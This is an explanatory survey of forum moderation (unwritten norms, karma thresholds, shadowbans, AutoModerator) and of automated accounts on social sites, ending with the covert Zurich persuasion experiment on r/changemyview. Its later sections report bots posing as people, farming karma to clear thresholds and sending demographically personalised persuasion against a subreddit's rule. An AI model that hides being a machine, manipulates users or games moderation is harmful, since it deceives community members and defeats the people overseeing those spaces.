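# AI agents in online communities with unwritten norms and hidden reputation systems

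## Unwritten norms, karma and shadowbans

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out its own actions over many steps. On a discussion forum, it might read a thread, write a comment, wait for replies and answer them, without a person approving each action. An agent's operator is the person or company that starts it and gives it its goal. Simpler automated accounts have posted in online communities for well over a decade, and AI agents began to join them in 2025.

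People built these communities for other people, and much of what governs them isn't on a rules page. Members enforce unwritten norms. Software scores accounts and uses the scores to decide whose posts appear, and some penalties take effect without notice to the user. Newcomers, whether human or agent, have to work out what is acceptable from limited feedback.

Much of the detailed research is about Reddit, which has more than 100,000 active communities called subreddits, each with its own topic and moderators.

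### Norms and the people who enforce them

A norm is a shared standard of acceptable behaviour that a group maintains by reacting to breaches, whether or not it is written down. A sanction is any penalty for a breach. On a forum, sanctions range from silence or a downvote to removing the post or banning the account.

Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet’s Hidden Rules*, treat a rule as a norm that somebody has formalised. They describe Reddit moderators who enforce norms behind the scenes and only sometimes publish them as rules. In an earlier survey they cite, about half of all subreddits had no explicit rules.

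Reddit's employees, known as admins, enforce a content policy across the whole site. Volunteer moderators run each subreddit and can remove posts and ban accounts. Where the written rules do not settle a case, moderators use their own judgement, a freedom called moderator discretion.

### Karma

Karma is a running score based on other members' votes on an account's posts and comments. By 1999, readers of the technology news site Slashdot were rating one another's comments, and Yochai Benkler's essay *Coase's Penguin, or Linux and the Nature of the Firm* describes how karma worked there. Users gained karma when their comments regularly earned high ratings. If a user had bad karma, their new comments could start at 0 or −1. A comment at −1 would probably get no ratings, so its author had almost no way to earn the karma back.

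Slashdot also let users from the oldest 90% of accounts review ten randomly chosen ratings. If reviewers repeatedly judged a rater's ratings unfair, that rater eventually lost the power to rate.

Researchers call this distributed moderation, because members at large decide what is worth reading. In *Slash(dot) and Burn*, Lampe and Resnick asked whether it could separate good comments from bad ones quickly and consistently, and answered with "a qualified yes". Members generally thought the ratings were fair, but much of a conversation could go by before they had identified its best and worst comments.

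Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, defines karma as roughly upvotes minus downvotes. *Single-Pass, Adaptive Natural Language Filtering* (2017) reproduces the forum's definition, which includes the warning that "some votes aren't counted to prevent abuse". Members therefore cannot work out their own score from the votes they see. They also need at least 500 karma to downvote others.

On Reddit, votes have less direct power. Guo and Caine (2025), in *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*, point out that votes make a post more or less prominent but never remove it directly; only moderators and their software do that. Karma can still keep a post from appearing through the karma threshold, a minimum score, often undisclosed, below which a community holds or removes an account's posts.

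### Penalties the author cannot see

A shadowban hides an account's posts from everyone except the account holder, who isn't told. In the mid-1980s, bulletin boards running the Citadel software had a "twit bit" that, when set on a troublesome user, stopped that user's messages from reaching other members. The term "shadow ban" probably comes from moderators at the site Something Awful in 2001. Hacker News introduced its version, known as hellbanning, in 2012 for spam and abuse.

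Reddit adopted sitewide shadowbans early, against spammers. TechRaptor reported that admins came to use them on other people as well, because Reddit had no other account-wide ban. In November 2015 the company introduced account suspensions. According to The Next Web's *Reddit replaces shadowbans with suspensions to punish spammers and trolls* (2015), suspended users get a message in their inbox, whereas shadowbanned users had received no notice and had to go through an unstructured process to get the ban lifted. SlashGear's *Reddit Ditches Shadowbans, Intros User Profile Suspensions* quoted Reddit's announcement, which called the shadowban "great for dealing with bots/spam rings but woefully inadequate for real human beings".

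That sentence allows Reddit to keep shadowbans for bots, and Reddit did keep them. Eight years later, *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari, 2023) described Reddit's administrators as still making extensive use of hidden moderation, through shadowbans on accounts and through silent removal, which takes down a single post without notice or explanation.

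These penalties are very hard for a poster to tell from ordinary indifference. Suchow and colleagues counted the posts on r/ShadowBan, a subreddit where a bot tells users whether they are shadowbanned. In the decade after the subreddit's creation in 2011, 52,539 people asked 94,173 times, and only 3.4% of those requests came from shadowbanned accounts. Some people presumably asked out of curiosity, so the count is a rough measure of suspicion.

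On other platforms, "shadowban" also covers milder restrictions. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) tested more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for three such restrictions: an account missing from suggestions, an account missing from search results, and tweets that other users could not open. At least one applied to 2.34% of profiles in a sample built outward from random accounts, compared with 0.50% in a sample built around French members of parliament. Twitter had attributed such cases to bugs, but the restricted accounts clustered among people who interacted with one another, a pattern that random bugs would be unlikely to produce.

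Platforms keep bans and scores hidden to make them harder for spammers to evade. A visible ban prompts a spammer to open a new account, which Suchow and colleagues give as the usual motive for shadowbanning. Michael Pryor of Fog Creek Software explained in 2006 that a spammer who comes back to check finds the message still in place and has no reason to try again. Hidden scores follow similar logic. If spammers know that a community holds posts from accounts with less than, say, 50 karma, they can aim for 50. Honest newcomers can't see the threshold either, and people disagree about whether the secrecy is worth that drawback.

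### AutoModerator and account ratings

Most filtering inside subreddits goes through AutoModerator, Reddit's rule-based tool. Volunteer moderators write a list of conditions, and AutoModerator automatically removes or flags posts that meet them. A condition can concern the text of a post or its author, including the author's karma (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024, *Post Guidance for Online Communities*). AutoModerator acts immediately, so a post can vanish before anyone has read it. Moderators can also configure it to shadowban a user within their own subreddit, a power they kept after the 2015 change.

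For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others about AutoModerator, Reddit's automated moderation tool. Moderators relied on it heavily. It saves them time and spares them some unpleasant reading, but "humans still have to clean up after it," as MIT Technology Review (2019) put it, because it matches patterns and misses nuance.

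Karma is a crude filter because it reflects popularity as much as good conduct. Reddit now also gives accounts a Contributor Quality Score, an internal rating that moderators can use in their filters. Its formula is not public, so a moderator can turn away low-rated accounts without knowing exactly what the rating measures, and the author of a rejected post knows even less. Poster eligibility rules, which set the conditions an account must meet before it may post in a given community, apply at the same stage.

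Some of Reddit's newer tools tell authors more than the older ones do. Post Guidance checks a draft against moderators' rules while the author is typing, and can show a message or block submission. In r/AskReddit, for example, it can refuse a title that does not end in a question mark. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, some of them Reddit employees at the time, tested it in a randomized experiment on 97,616 users in 33 subreddits over 63 days. People who had the feature submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more posts were still up after 72 hours. AutoModerator removed 34.9% fewer posts. Removals by human moderators did not change significantly, which may mean that advance warnings work for rules that can be written as patterns but do little for those that require a moderator's judgement. It may also mean that posts AutoModerator would once have caught now reached a moderator instead.

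### What moderators actually remove

When norms are unwritten, the record of what moderators remove is the closest thing to a written version. Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected Reddit comments as users posted them between May 2016 and March 2017, then checked a day later which ones moderators had removed, which gave them about 4.6 million comments. They discarded AutoModerator's notices and replies to removed comments, because moderators often delete a comment's replies along with it. They then kept only the 100 English-language subreddits with the most removals, which left 2,831,664 removed comments.

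The team next estimated what each subreddit's moderators would have done with comments removed elsewhere. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort text into categories, on comments its moderators had removed and an equal number they had left up. Each classifier then predicted whether its own subreddit's moderators would remove each of the 2.8 million comments.

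The team took comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers marked for removal as evidence of "macro" norms, which hold across most of Reddit. To find narrower norms, the team grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree. This produced six clusters of 3 to 43 subreddits each and left four subreddits that resembled no other. "Meso" norms are particular to a cluster, and "micro" norms to a single subreddit. Finally, software sorted the comments into topics, and three annotators read ten comments from each topic and wrote down which norm the comments seemed to break.

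Most of the eight macro norms are ones a stranger would guess, such as the bans on racist or homophobic slurs, personal attacks and pornographic links. The norms also prohibit abusing or criticising the moderators, and telling people they are too sensitive.

The 21 meso norms are harder to guess. In a cluster that includes r/science and r/AskHistorians, moderators remove jokes and personal reactions. A cluster of mostly gaming subreddits has a norm against personal anecdotes. In two clusters totaling 21 subreddits, moderators tend to remove comments that only say thank you. Such a comment would seem very safe to a newcomer, but it clutters a long discussion for other readers.

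One of the 15 micro norms is that r/AskReddit moderators remove comments that cite Wikipedia as a source, although no written rule forbids it. Moderators of r/askscience remove explanations based on high-school science, and those of r/BlackPeopleTwitter remove comments that merely agree. A habit that goes unnoticed in one subreddit can therefore get a comment removed in another.

The macro norms are better supported than the narrower ones because they rest on near-unanimous predictions. The narrower norms depend on classifiers with an average F1 score of 71.4% (a measure lowered by both missed removals and false alarms, with 100% as perfect), and on annotators who were outsiders to the communities and could not see the conversation around a comment. The annotators failed to name a norm for 32 of the 100 topics. One meso norm in the largest cluster is a ban on "excessive hedging", but its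 example, which begins "maybe that is how you interpreted it but", could easily come from a quarrel that a moderator removed for some other reason. The team also had no systematic way to separate AutoModerator's removals from human ones, so a few of these norms may just be word filters.

The record of removals is also incomplete because moderators miss most violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimated that in 2016 moderators removed one in twenty comments that broke norms against behaviour such as personal attacks and bigotry, and in 2020 they removed one in ten. Somebody who studies a subreddit by reading what is still there will see many unpunished breaches and could reasonably take them for accepted behaviour.

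### One post from a new account

Suppose someone registers on Reddit and an hour later asks r/relationshipadvice what to do about an aunt who reads other people's letters. Posts there must give the age and gender of both people in a set format, such as [24M] for a 24-year-old man, but the writer hasn't noticed this rule. The other filters below are hypothetical, but Reddit or its moderators can apply all of them.

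Reddit's sitewide enforcement applies to the post first. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, a filing with the state of California, describes proactive moderation and user reports, with automated tools that help decide what to review first. If Reddit has shadowbanned the account or silently removes this one post, the writer still sees the post on the page as usual, but nobody else does, and Reddit sends no message. A moderator of the subreddit can still approve a post from a shadowbanned account, which makes it visible to others.

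The post must then meet any karma minimum the subreddit has set. An hour-old account has almost no karma, so a subreddit with a minimum will hold the post for review or remove it. The moderators may not have written an automatic message to explain this to the writer, and if they have, it may say that the account falls short without giving the minimum.

If the account clears the minimum, AutoModerator checks the text and finds no ages. The writer has the best chance of a useful answer at this stage, because AutoModerator can reply to a removed post with the reason and a link for contacting the moderators. Chandrasekharan and colleagues reproduce one such notice from a subreddit for images, which includes instructions on which menu option to click to get the right kind of link. If the subreddit had turned on Post Guidance, the writer could have seen the requirement before submitting.

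The writer adds the ages and tries again, and this time a human moderator reads the post. The moderator may think it is a family matter that belongs elsewhere, or that somebody made it up. The written rules may not cover either case, so the moderator has to use discretion, and may or may not explain a removal. The writer learns no more from an approval. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (Lambert, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes moderators as having "a toolbox of punishments" and reports that they have asked for help finding and rewarding good contributions.

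The account's newness may also count against it, though the evidence is indirect. Guo and Caine used moderation logs from 340 subreddits in 2019 to compare ordinary accounts with throwaways. People create throwaways for one short-lived purpose, and to others they look much like new accounts. Throwaways had content removed more often. Guo and Caine attributed this to more frequent rule-breaking and found that moderators otherwise treated the two kinds of account alike.

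A post that gets through all this reaches the members, who vote on it. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) reports that some moderators would like members to do more of the regulating by voting. The writer can see the score but not the reasons for it. A few downvotes might mean that the question was dull, the tone was wrong or the topic comes up every week. No votes might mean that nobody cared, or that the post never became visible.

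The votes then count toward the account's karma, which must meet the threshold the next time the writer posts. If the threshold blocks every post, the account gets no votes and its score doesn't change. A Slashdot user stuck at −1 had the same problem, although a Reddit user can earn karma in a subreddit that sets no minimum.

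## What removals and silence teach people

AI agents that post in online communities get the same ambiguous feedback as human newcomers, so how well people learn from it is the natural comparison. People seem to adjust when a platform tells them it has removed something they posted, especially if it gives a reason, but there is little sign that they learn from penalties they cannot see.

### Removals that come with a reason

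Moderators and their software remove about a fifth of all Reddit posts. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after their posts were removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason for it. Users who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. This may be partly because users who read guidelines tend to be more committed already.

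In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to study the explanations moderators gave for removals. They sorted the explanations by topic and linked them to the same users' later activity, including how many posts they submitted and how many of those posts were removed. The explanations often described the community's norms. According to a summary in *Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024), users who received meaningful explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Moderators did not assign explanations at random, though, and subreddits that explain removals may also have clearer rules.

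In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) collected 11.8 million explained removals on Reddit from January 2021 to December 2025, involving 9.3 million users. They compared notices from bots, from moderators' personal accounts and from "modteam" accounts, which speak for a subreddit's moderators collectively. For each user, they estimated the probability of an unusually steep drop in posting, which they called self-censorship, and of an unusually high rate of further removals, which they called resistance. They defined compliance as the probability that neither occurred.

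Compliance was highest after notices from bots. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.078 higher than after modteam notices and 0.045 higher than after notices from personal accounts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take automated notices less personally.

Bots also explain different kinds of violations. Of their 10.2 million explanations, 5.6 million concerned account issues, such as too little karma or an account that was too new. The bots' advantage appeared for every type of violation, so this mix can't fully explain it. Still, someone whose account is too new can comply just by waiting, without learning any norm.

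Notices that gave reasons were associated with less resistance after formatting violations, but more after account issues. Zhou and colleagues take this to suggest that reasons help when there is a clear rule and the user can fix the mistake. Only 33 of the 480 combinations of wording and circumstance they tested held up after correction for the number of tests, so the broad comparison between bots and people is more reliable.

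Public explanations can also reach onlookers. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) used 85.5 million posts from r/AskReddit and r/science to match users who had seen someone else's removal explanation in June 2022 with similar users who had not. Those who had seen one later posted and interacted more. This benefits the community, but it is weak evidence that the onlookers had learned what moderators remove.

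### Removals that nobody explains

Many removals come with no explanation. *Through the Looking Glass* (2020) examined five months of public moderation logs from 204 subreddits, covering more than half a million removals by moderators and AutoModerator. Subreddits often used AutoModerator to remove newcomers' posts for insufficient karma and to remove uncivil comments that matched a list of keywords. They did not notify the users, and none of their written rules mentioned either practice.

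A newcomer to one of these communities could read every rule and still not know why a post had disappeared. Interviews with 13 moderators revealed several reasons: not all moderators favoured transparency, Reddit's app and site design often hindered those who wanted to explain removals, and there was no standard process for appeals.

Zhou and colleagues' dataset includes millions of bot notices about account issues, which shows that many subreddits now tell people when karma or account age is the problem. It is unclear how many still don't, because the dataset contains only removals that came with an explanation.

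### Deleting with a warning and hiding without one

The best evidence on whether people learn from a penalty they can't see comes from Facebook. Its software scores how likely each comment is to break the policy on violence and incitement. Facebook hides a comment that scores above one threshold, so other people see it only if they switch to a view of all comments. If the score is above a higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and warns the author.

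In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) used the thresholds as a natural experiment. Comments that score just above and just below a threshold are much alike, but Facebook usually penalises only those above it. If the two groups of commenters then behave differently, the penalty is the likely cause. User reports and other systems also affect what Facebook takes down, so the researchers divided the jump in later behaviour at the threshold by the jump in the share of comments penalised. Their data covered 412 million comments by adults in the United States from June to August 2022.

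First-time offenders just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the following week. Deleting a comment and warning its author cut that average by 0.12, or about half, and cut the number of comments posted that week by 4.6, from about 13. The drop in commenting faded and was no longer statistically significant after three weeks, while the drop in violations lasted through all four weeks of follow-up. People had apparently gone back to commenting and were breaking the policy less.

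Hiding had no statistically significant effect on violations over the following week in a sample of more than 700,000 first-time offenders. The estimated change was 0.007.

The warning may not explain why deletion and hiding had different effects, because deletion also removes the comment completely and applies to worse comments. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that hiding might have had an effect at a different threshold. Facebook would have hidden most of the deleted comments if it hadn't deleted them, so the estimate for deletion mostly compares it with hiding and may be too low.

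In threads with no more than 20 comments, other participants also broke the policy less after Facebook deleted somebody's comment. Facebook gave them no sign of the deletion, so they can't have learned from it. They may have had less to react to.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomized trials of filtering on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who join under their real names. Each trial included 100,000 members. In the first, which began in August 2022, Nextdoor hid reported comments from half of the members if a model predicted that moderators would remove the comments. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12%, because many people had already read a comment by the time anyone reported it.

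The second trial began in November 2023 and used a much stronger filter. Google's Perspective API, a tool that scores text for rudeness, rated posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them. Nextdoor kept high-scoring ones out of the newsfeed for half of the members, who then viewed offensive posts 95% less often. In both trials, members with the filter visited and posted about as much as members without it, and the filter did not reduce how much offensive content they wrote.

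Grüning and Katsaros attribute these null results to filtering that nobody is told about. They think the obvious difference between deletion and hiding on Facebook is whether the author is notified. Their trials can't test this explanation directly, because Nextdoor randomised who saw offensive content and hid offensive posts from everyone in the filtered group, whichever group the author was in. The trials show that seeing less offensive content did not make people write less of it, but they can't show whether authors would learn from having their own posts hidden.

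Offensive comments were also rare in the second trial's data, averaging about 0.002 per member. The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect was roughly half that rate, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

### How people decide they have been shadowbanned

People are not told when they have been shadowbanned, so they look for signs. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a US non-profit, surveyed social media users about their experiences of moderation for a report by Nicholas. The sample was 1,205 people in the United States, according to Built In's *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?* *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) reports that, of those who thought they had been shadowbanned, 44% cited a fall in engagement such as likes and views, and 42% had used a second account to check whether their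 posts were visible.

Checking from a second account is much better than watching for a drop in engagement, because it shows directly whether other people can see the post. Engagement can fall for many other reasons.

People who suspected a shadowban on Reddit seldom mentioned checking whether others could see their profile. Suchow and colleagues messaged 500 users who had posted on r/ShadowBan in 2021 and asked why. The most common symptom, reported by 16%, was less engagement than they expected. Another 10.6% had noticed a post was gone. Only 2.7% said their profile was invisible to a friend or in a private browser window. Some people pointed to a possible cause instead, usually something controversial they had written (5.5%). Others described technical glitches that a shadowban would not produce.

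A folk theory is a layperson's account of how a system works. Savolainen (2022), in *The shadow banning controversy*, uses "algorithmic folklore" for beliefs about moderation that people pass on informally and that may conflict with what platforms say. Some users also test one another's suspicions and share the results. The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning: Some Marginalized Social Media Users Believe Their Content Is Suppressed* (2024) calls this "collaborative algorithm investigation".

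Platforms have given users some reason to doubt official denials of shadowbanning. Facebook and Instagram acknowledged in 2018 that they reduced the reach of "borderline" posts, and other large platforms later announced similar policies. The usual explanations for a reported shadowban are a glitch, unengaging content, or chance, according to Inforrm (2022), a blog about the media. In a survey of 1,006 users that Inforrm cites, 9.2% said they had been shadowbanned.

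Suchow and colleagues represent the folk theory as a Bayesian network, a diagram of events linked by probabilities. How readily someone blames a shadowban when a post gets little response depends on how common they think shadowbans are and what else they think could explain it. A platform could therefore change how often people suspect shadowbans without changing its moderation, for example by announcing whether it uses them.

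A wrong theory can be hard to give up. Ibrahim and Girmay describe TikTok creators who change what they post to test or evade a penalty they suspect. If a creator drops a topic after an unusually bad week, their views would often have recovered anyway, but the recovery looks like proof that the platform was suppressing the topic.

### Measuring shadowbans from outside

Researchers can test far more accounts than any one user can, but they have the same difficulty identifying causes. In 2020, Le Merrer and colleagues used three checks to test the visibility of Twitter accounts directly. An account that failed a check was less visible at that moment, although Twitter may have used other restrictions that the checks missed.

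To look for the reason accounts were restricted, Le Merrer and colleagues trained a program to tell restricted accounts from unrestricted ones using 18 features of their public profiles, such as the number of posts and followers. It was right 80.6% of the time on a sample where guessing would have scored 50%. No single feature separated the two groups. Users with at least one restricted contact were also nearly four times as likely to be restricted.

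The evidence about automated accounts is mixed. In the network around accounts that a bot-tracking site had listed as "trollbots", 1.97% of users were restricted, slightly less than the 2.34% around randomly chosen accounts. But most of those users were the bots' contacts and may well have been human. Ibrahim and Girmay cite a 2023 study by Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes that repeatedly tested about 25,000 US accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and concentrated among accounts that behaved like bots.

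Researchers can use public view counts to look for subtler penalties. Galeazzi and colleagues analysed more than 40 million posts on X (formerly Twitter) about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US election. After adjusting for the author's popularity, they found that the typical post with an external link was about eight times less visible than one without in the Ukraine data, and about four times less in the election data. The political slant and reliability of the linked site made no difference. They couldn't inspect X's ranking algorithm, so they could only infer its role, but users who suspected that links hurt their reach were probably right.

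Ibrahim and Girmay show how easily such comparisons can go wrong. In April 2026 they recorded the views of 2,753 TikTok videos from 67 political accounts every hour, collecting 556,946 observations. When they treated the observations as independent, one side of a political topic appeared to get less reach, with odds against chance of more than 10^140 to 1 by the usual test. When they compared accounts instead, the difference disappeared.

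The hourly counts for one video are hardly independent, since a video with few views at noon will probably have few at one o'clock. The side that seemed to be suppressed also had larger accounts, which made its views per follower look low, and on one topic it posted mostly in Arabic. Someone who counts their posts that got little response can make the same mistake on a smaller scale.

### How much a run of silence proves

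A worked example shows how far silence can take somebody who reasons carefully. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a visible post gets no reply 60% of the time, that a shadowbanned account never gets a reply, and that a member starts with a 10% suspicion of being shadowbanned. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance of a shadowban after k silent posts in a row is

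0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6^k)

The 0.1 in the numerator is the chance that the account is shadowbanned, in which case silence is certain. The other term is the chance that the account is fine and all k posts went unanswered anyway. One unanswered post raises the probability of a shadowban from 10% to about 16%, five raise it to 59%, and ten raise it to 95%. A single reply would reduce it to zero.

The result depends heavily on how likely the member thought a shadowban was at the start. A member who starts at 3.4%, the share of r/ShadowBan requests that came from shadowbanned accounts, reaches 85% after ten silent posts. Even 3.4% is probably too high for an ordinary member, because people who post in r/ShadowBan already have some reason to worry.

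It also matters whether the silences are independent. Suppose half of all members get no reply to 30% of their posts, and the other half get no reply to 90%. The average is still 60%, but ten unanswered posts are now more likely to come from a member who rarely gets replies than from one who has been shadowbanned.

| Silent posts in a row | 10% starting suspicion | 3.4% starting suspicion | 10% starting suspicion, members differ |
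|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 6% | 16% |
| 5 | 59% | 31% | 27% |
| 10 | 95% | 85% | 39% |

A member can learn more by checking from a second account whether a post is visible than from ten posts that got no reply. On Reddit, this check can still mislead, because a missing post may have been removed individually rather than hidden by a restriction on the whole account, and a visible post may be visible only because a moderator approved it.

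### How much silence reveals about the rule

Finding out what caused a penalty is harder than finding out that there is one. Suppose, again for illustration, that posts vary in eight features, such as whether they contain a link, a joke or a personal anecdote. The community has an unwritten rule against some of these features and penalizes a post that has any forbidden feature. Each feature is either forbidden or allowed, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. Identifying the right one takes 8 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

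If a moderator gave every post a clear yes or no, the member could test one feature at a time and know the rule after eight posts. No method could guarantee finding the rule in fewer posts, because each answer gives at most one bit of information.

Now suppose the only feedback is whether anybody replies. Posts that break the rule never get a reply, and acceptable posts get one 40% of the time. If a post is equally likely to be acceptable or not, the member starts with one bit of uncertainty about it. The post gets a reply 20% of the time, which proves it was acceptable and removes all the uncertainty. Otherwise, silence raises the probability of a breach only from 50% to 62.5% and leaves 0.95 bits. On average about 0.76 bits remain, so the post yields about 0.24. At that rate, the member needs at least 34 posts to collect 8 bits.

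That minimum is optimistic. Suppose the member tests each feature separately and gives up on it after six posts are met with silence, at which point the feature is about 96% likely to be forbidden. If half of the features are forbidden, testing them all takes about 34 posts on average, and the member still has a 17% chance of getting at least one wrong.

This experiment is harder to run in a real community. Moderators miss most violations, so a reply is only weak evidence that a post followed the norms. If the account is shadowbanned, no post gets a reply, whether or not it breaks the rule. A member who ran the whole experiment would also break the rule more than twenty times, and might well be banned before the answer was clear.

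Most people can rule out many of the 256 possible rules at the start, based on the written guidelines, their experience elsewhere and what other members post.

Records of moderators' decisions would help members much more than silence does. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) used such records to extract subreddits' unwritten criteria as tables of words and phrases, scored by how strongly each is associated with removal. The tables predicted removals about as well as neural networks did, and they revealed patterns that nobody had documented, such as differences in the language that communities tolerate. The study had labelled examples of what moderators removed and kept, which a member whose posts meet only silence does not have.

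## Automated accounts from 2011 to the ChangeMyView experiment

Automated accounts encountered these filters and norms long before AI agents did. Operators fixed the early accounts' behaviour in advance, so the accounts could not adapt to penalties. Their history is mostly about who noticed them and how.

### Friend requests on Facebook

In *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2011) tested how easily fake accounts could join people's social circles on Facebook. For eight weeks, they ran 102 socialbots, which are software-controlled profiles that pass for people. The bots first sent friend requests to users picked at random, and 19% accepted. They then sent requests to friends of the people who had accepted, and 59% accepted. In total, 3,055 of 8,570 requests succeeded.

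Mutual friends worked as an informal reputation score. A stranger with none looked suspicious, but each accepted friend request made the next more likely to succeed. The study made it hard to keep assuming, as some proposed defences had, that fake accounts would struggle to form many links with real users. Facebook blocked only 20 of the 102 profiles, apparently because users had flagged them as spam, so its defence still depended on members becoming suspicious.

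### A language model on r/AskReddit

The socialbots hardly had to write anything, but in October 2020 an account called thegentlemetre spent about a week answering questions on r/AskReddit with text from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had introduced that summer. Its comments touched on suicide, immigration and conspiracy theories, and other users replied to them and upvoted them as they would anyone's.

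Philip Winston, a software engineer, became suspicious because the account posted answers several paragraphs long within seconds of a question. The text came from Philosopher AI, an app built on GPT-3. The app's developer cut off the account's access, and the posts stopped.

The account's timing gave it away more than its writing did. The developer, rather than Reddit or a moderator, stopped it by cutting off its access to GPT-3. This worked because few people had direct access to the model in 2020. Operators can now choose from many models, including ones they can run themselves, so cutting off one source would achieve much less.

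### Suspicion as evidence on Stack Overflow

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by 5 December Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had temporarily banned answers written with it. The moderators explained that these answers looked plausible but were wrong too often, and that people were posting them faster than volunteers could check them. An expert may need several minutes to see what is wrong with a fluent answer that anyone can produce in seconds.

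The ban did not specify how moderators should identify posts written by ChatGPT. In late May 2023, the site's owner, Stack Exchange, told moderators across its network to stop suspending users and deleting posts merely because they suspected AI use. The company considered detection software unreliable and worried about false positives (human accounts wrongly treated as automated).

That worry was reasonable. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers come from AI, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the answers people wrote. It would flag 45 AI answers and about 48 human ones, so a moderator who trusted its flags would be wrong about half the time.

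Moderators replied that they also looked at an account's history and at oddities in the text. They objected that the company's private instructions were stricter than its published ones. On 5 June 2023 they went on strike, and more than 100 eventually took part. The strike ended in August, after the two sides agreed on the kinds of evidence moderators could act on. Both sides had accepted the written rule, but they disagreed about moderators' discretion because a post's text was no longer enough to establish who had written it.

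### Labelled bots that had to earn karma

Communities can also reject bots that disclose what they are. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (Zhong, Phadke and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers used five Reddit accounts in 2023 to reply to people who rejected climate science. They chose r/climateskeptics and r/conspiracy partly because both communities' rules explicitly allowed bots, and they saw other bots posting there without being banned. Each account's profile identified it as a bot.

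New accounts had too little karma to be credible, so the team commented in gaming subreddits for a few weeks until each account had about 100. The bots then looked for terms that r/climateskeptics members used in a distinctive way, such as "mid-Holocene" or "chaos theory", and answered with a polite counterargument. The researchers wrote some of these messages and used ChatGPT to produce variations.

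Local vocabulary was hard to transfer from one community to another. In r/climateskeptics, 36 of 46 replies were relevant to the discussion, compared with only 6 of 16 in r/conspiracy. One bot responded to "chaos theory" with a message about climate in an unrelated conversation.

Moderators of r/climateskeptics banned several of the accounts, even though a written rule allowed bots. They gave no explanation and did not answer the team's questions. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the community may have been rejecting outside attempts to discuss climate science. That is plausible, but moderators might also ban an account for being repetitive or off topic. The label was also easy to miss because it appeared only in the profile, and the team had varied the accounts' wording partly so that members would not feel they were talking to a machine.

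### Thirty-four accounts on r/changemyview

The largest covert test of the period took place on r/changemyview, a subreddit with about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". The rules require every direct reply to challenge some part of the original post, and they forbid undisclosed AI-generated comments.

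Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team associated with the University of Zurich broke that rule to find out how persuasive language models are outside the laboratory. The researchers have never named themselves publicly. According to Ho's Washington Post report, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, they started 34 accounts. Reddit shadowbanned 21 of them within two weeks, and the team continued with the other 13. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas.

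A fixed procedure, described in the team's draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), made most of the decisions, so these were not quite AI agents. A program first screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. Language models drafted 16 replies, and another model judged them in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the winner for harmful content before it was posted.

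In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. For the community-aligned condition, the team further trained (fine-tuned) a model on comments that had earned deltas.

| Condition | Models that wrote the replies | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
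|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The same three | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | Fine-tuned GPT-4o only | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | None | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The accounts also collected more than 10,000 comment karma. The personalised condition's success rate would have put it in the 99th percentile of members who had posted at least 30 comments over the previous year.

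The comparison with people is weaker than the comparison among the three conditions. The team randomised which condition answered a post, but the human repliers chose their own posts and how carefully to write. Each AI reply was also selected as the best of 16 drafts, a step the human replies did not go through.

The researchers also analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts they commented on, because they discarded posts that were later deleted. People who lose interest in a discussion are probably more likely to delete their post and less likely to award a delta. If the human baseline includes replies to deleted posts, then excluding those posts only for the AI accounts inflated the accounts' success rate. Across all 1,783 comments, the accounts earned deltas at a rate of about 7.7%. That is still almost three times the human baseline, but only about half the average of the three rates in the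 draft.

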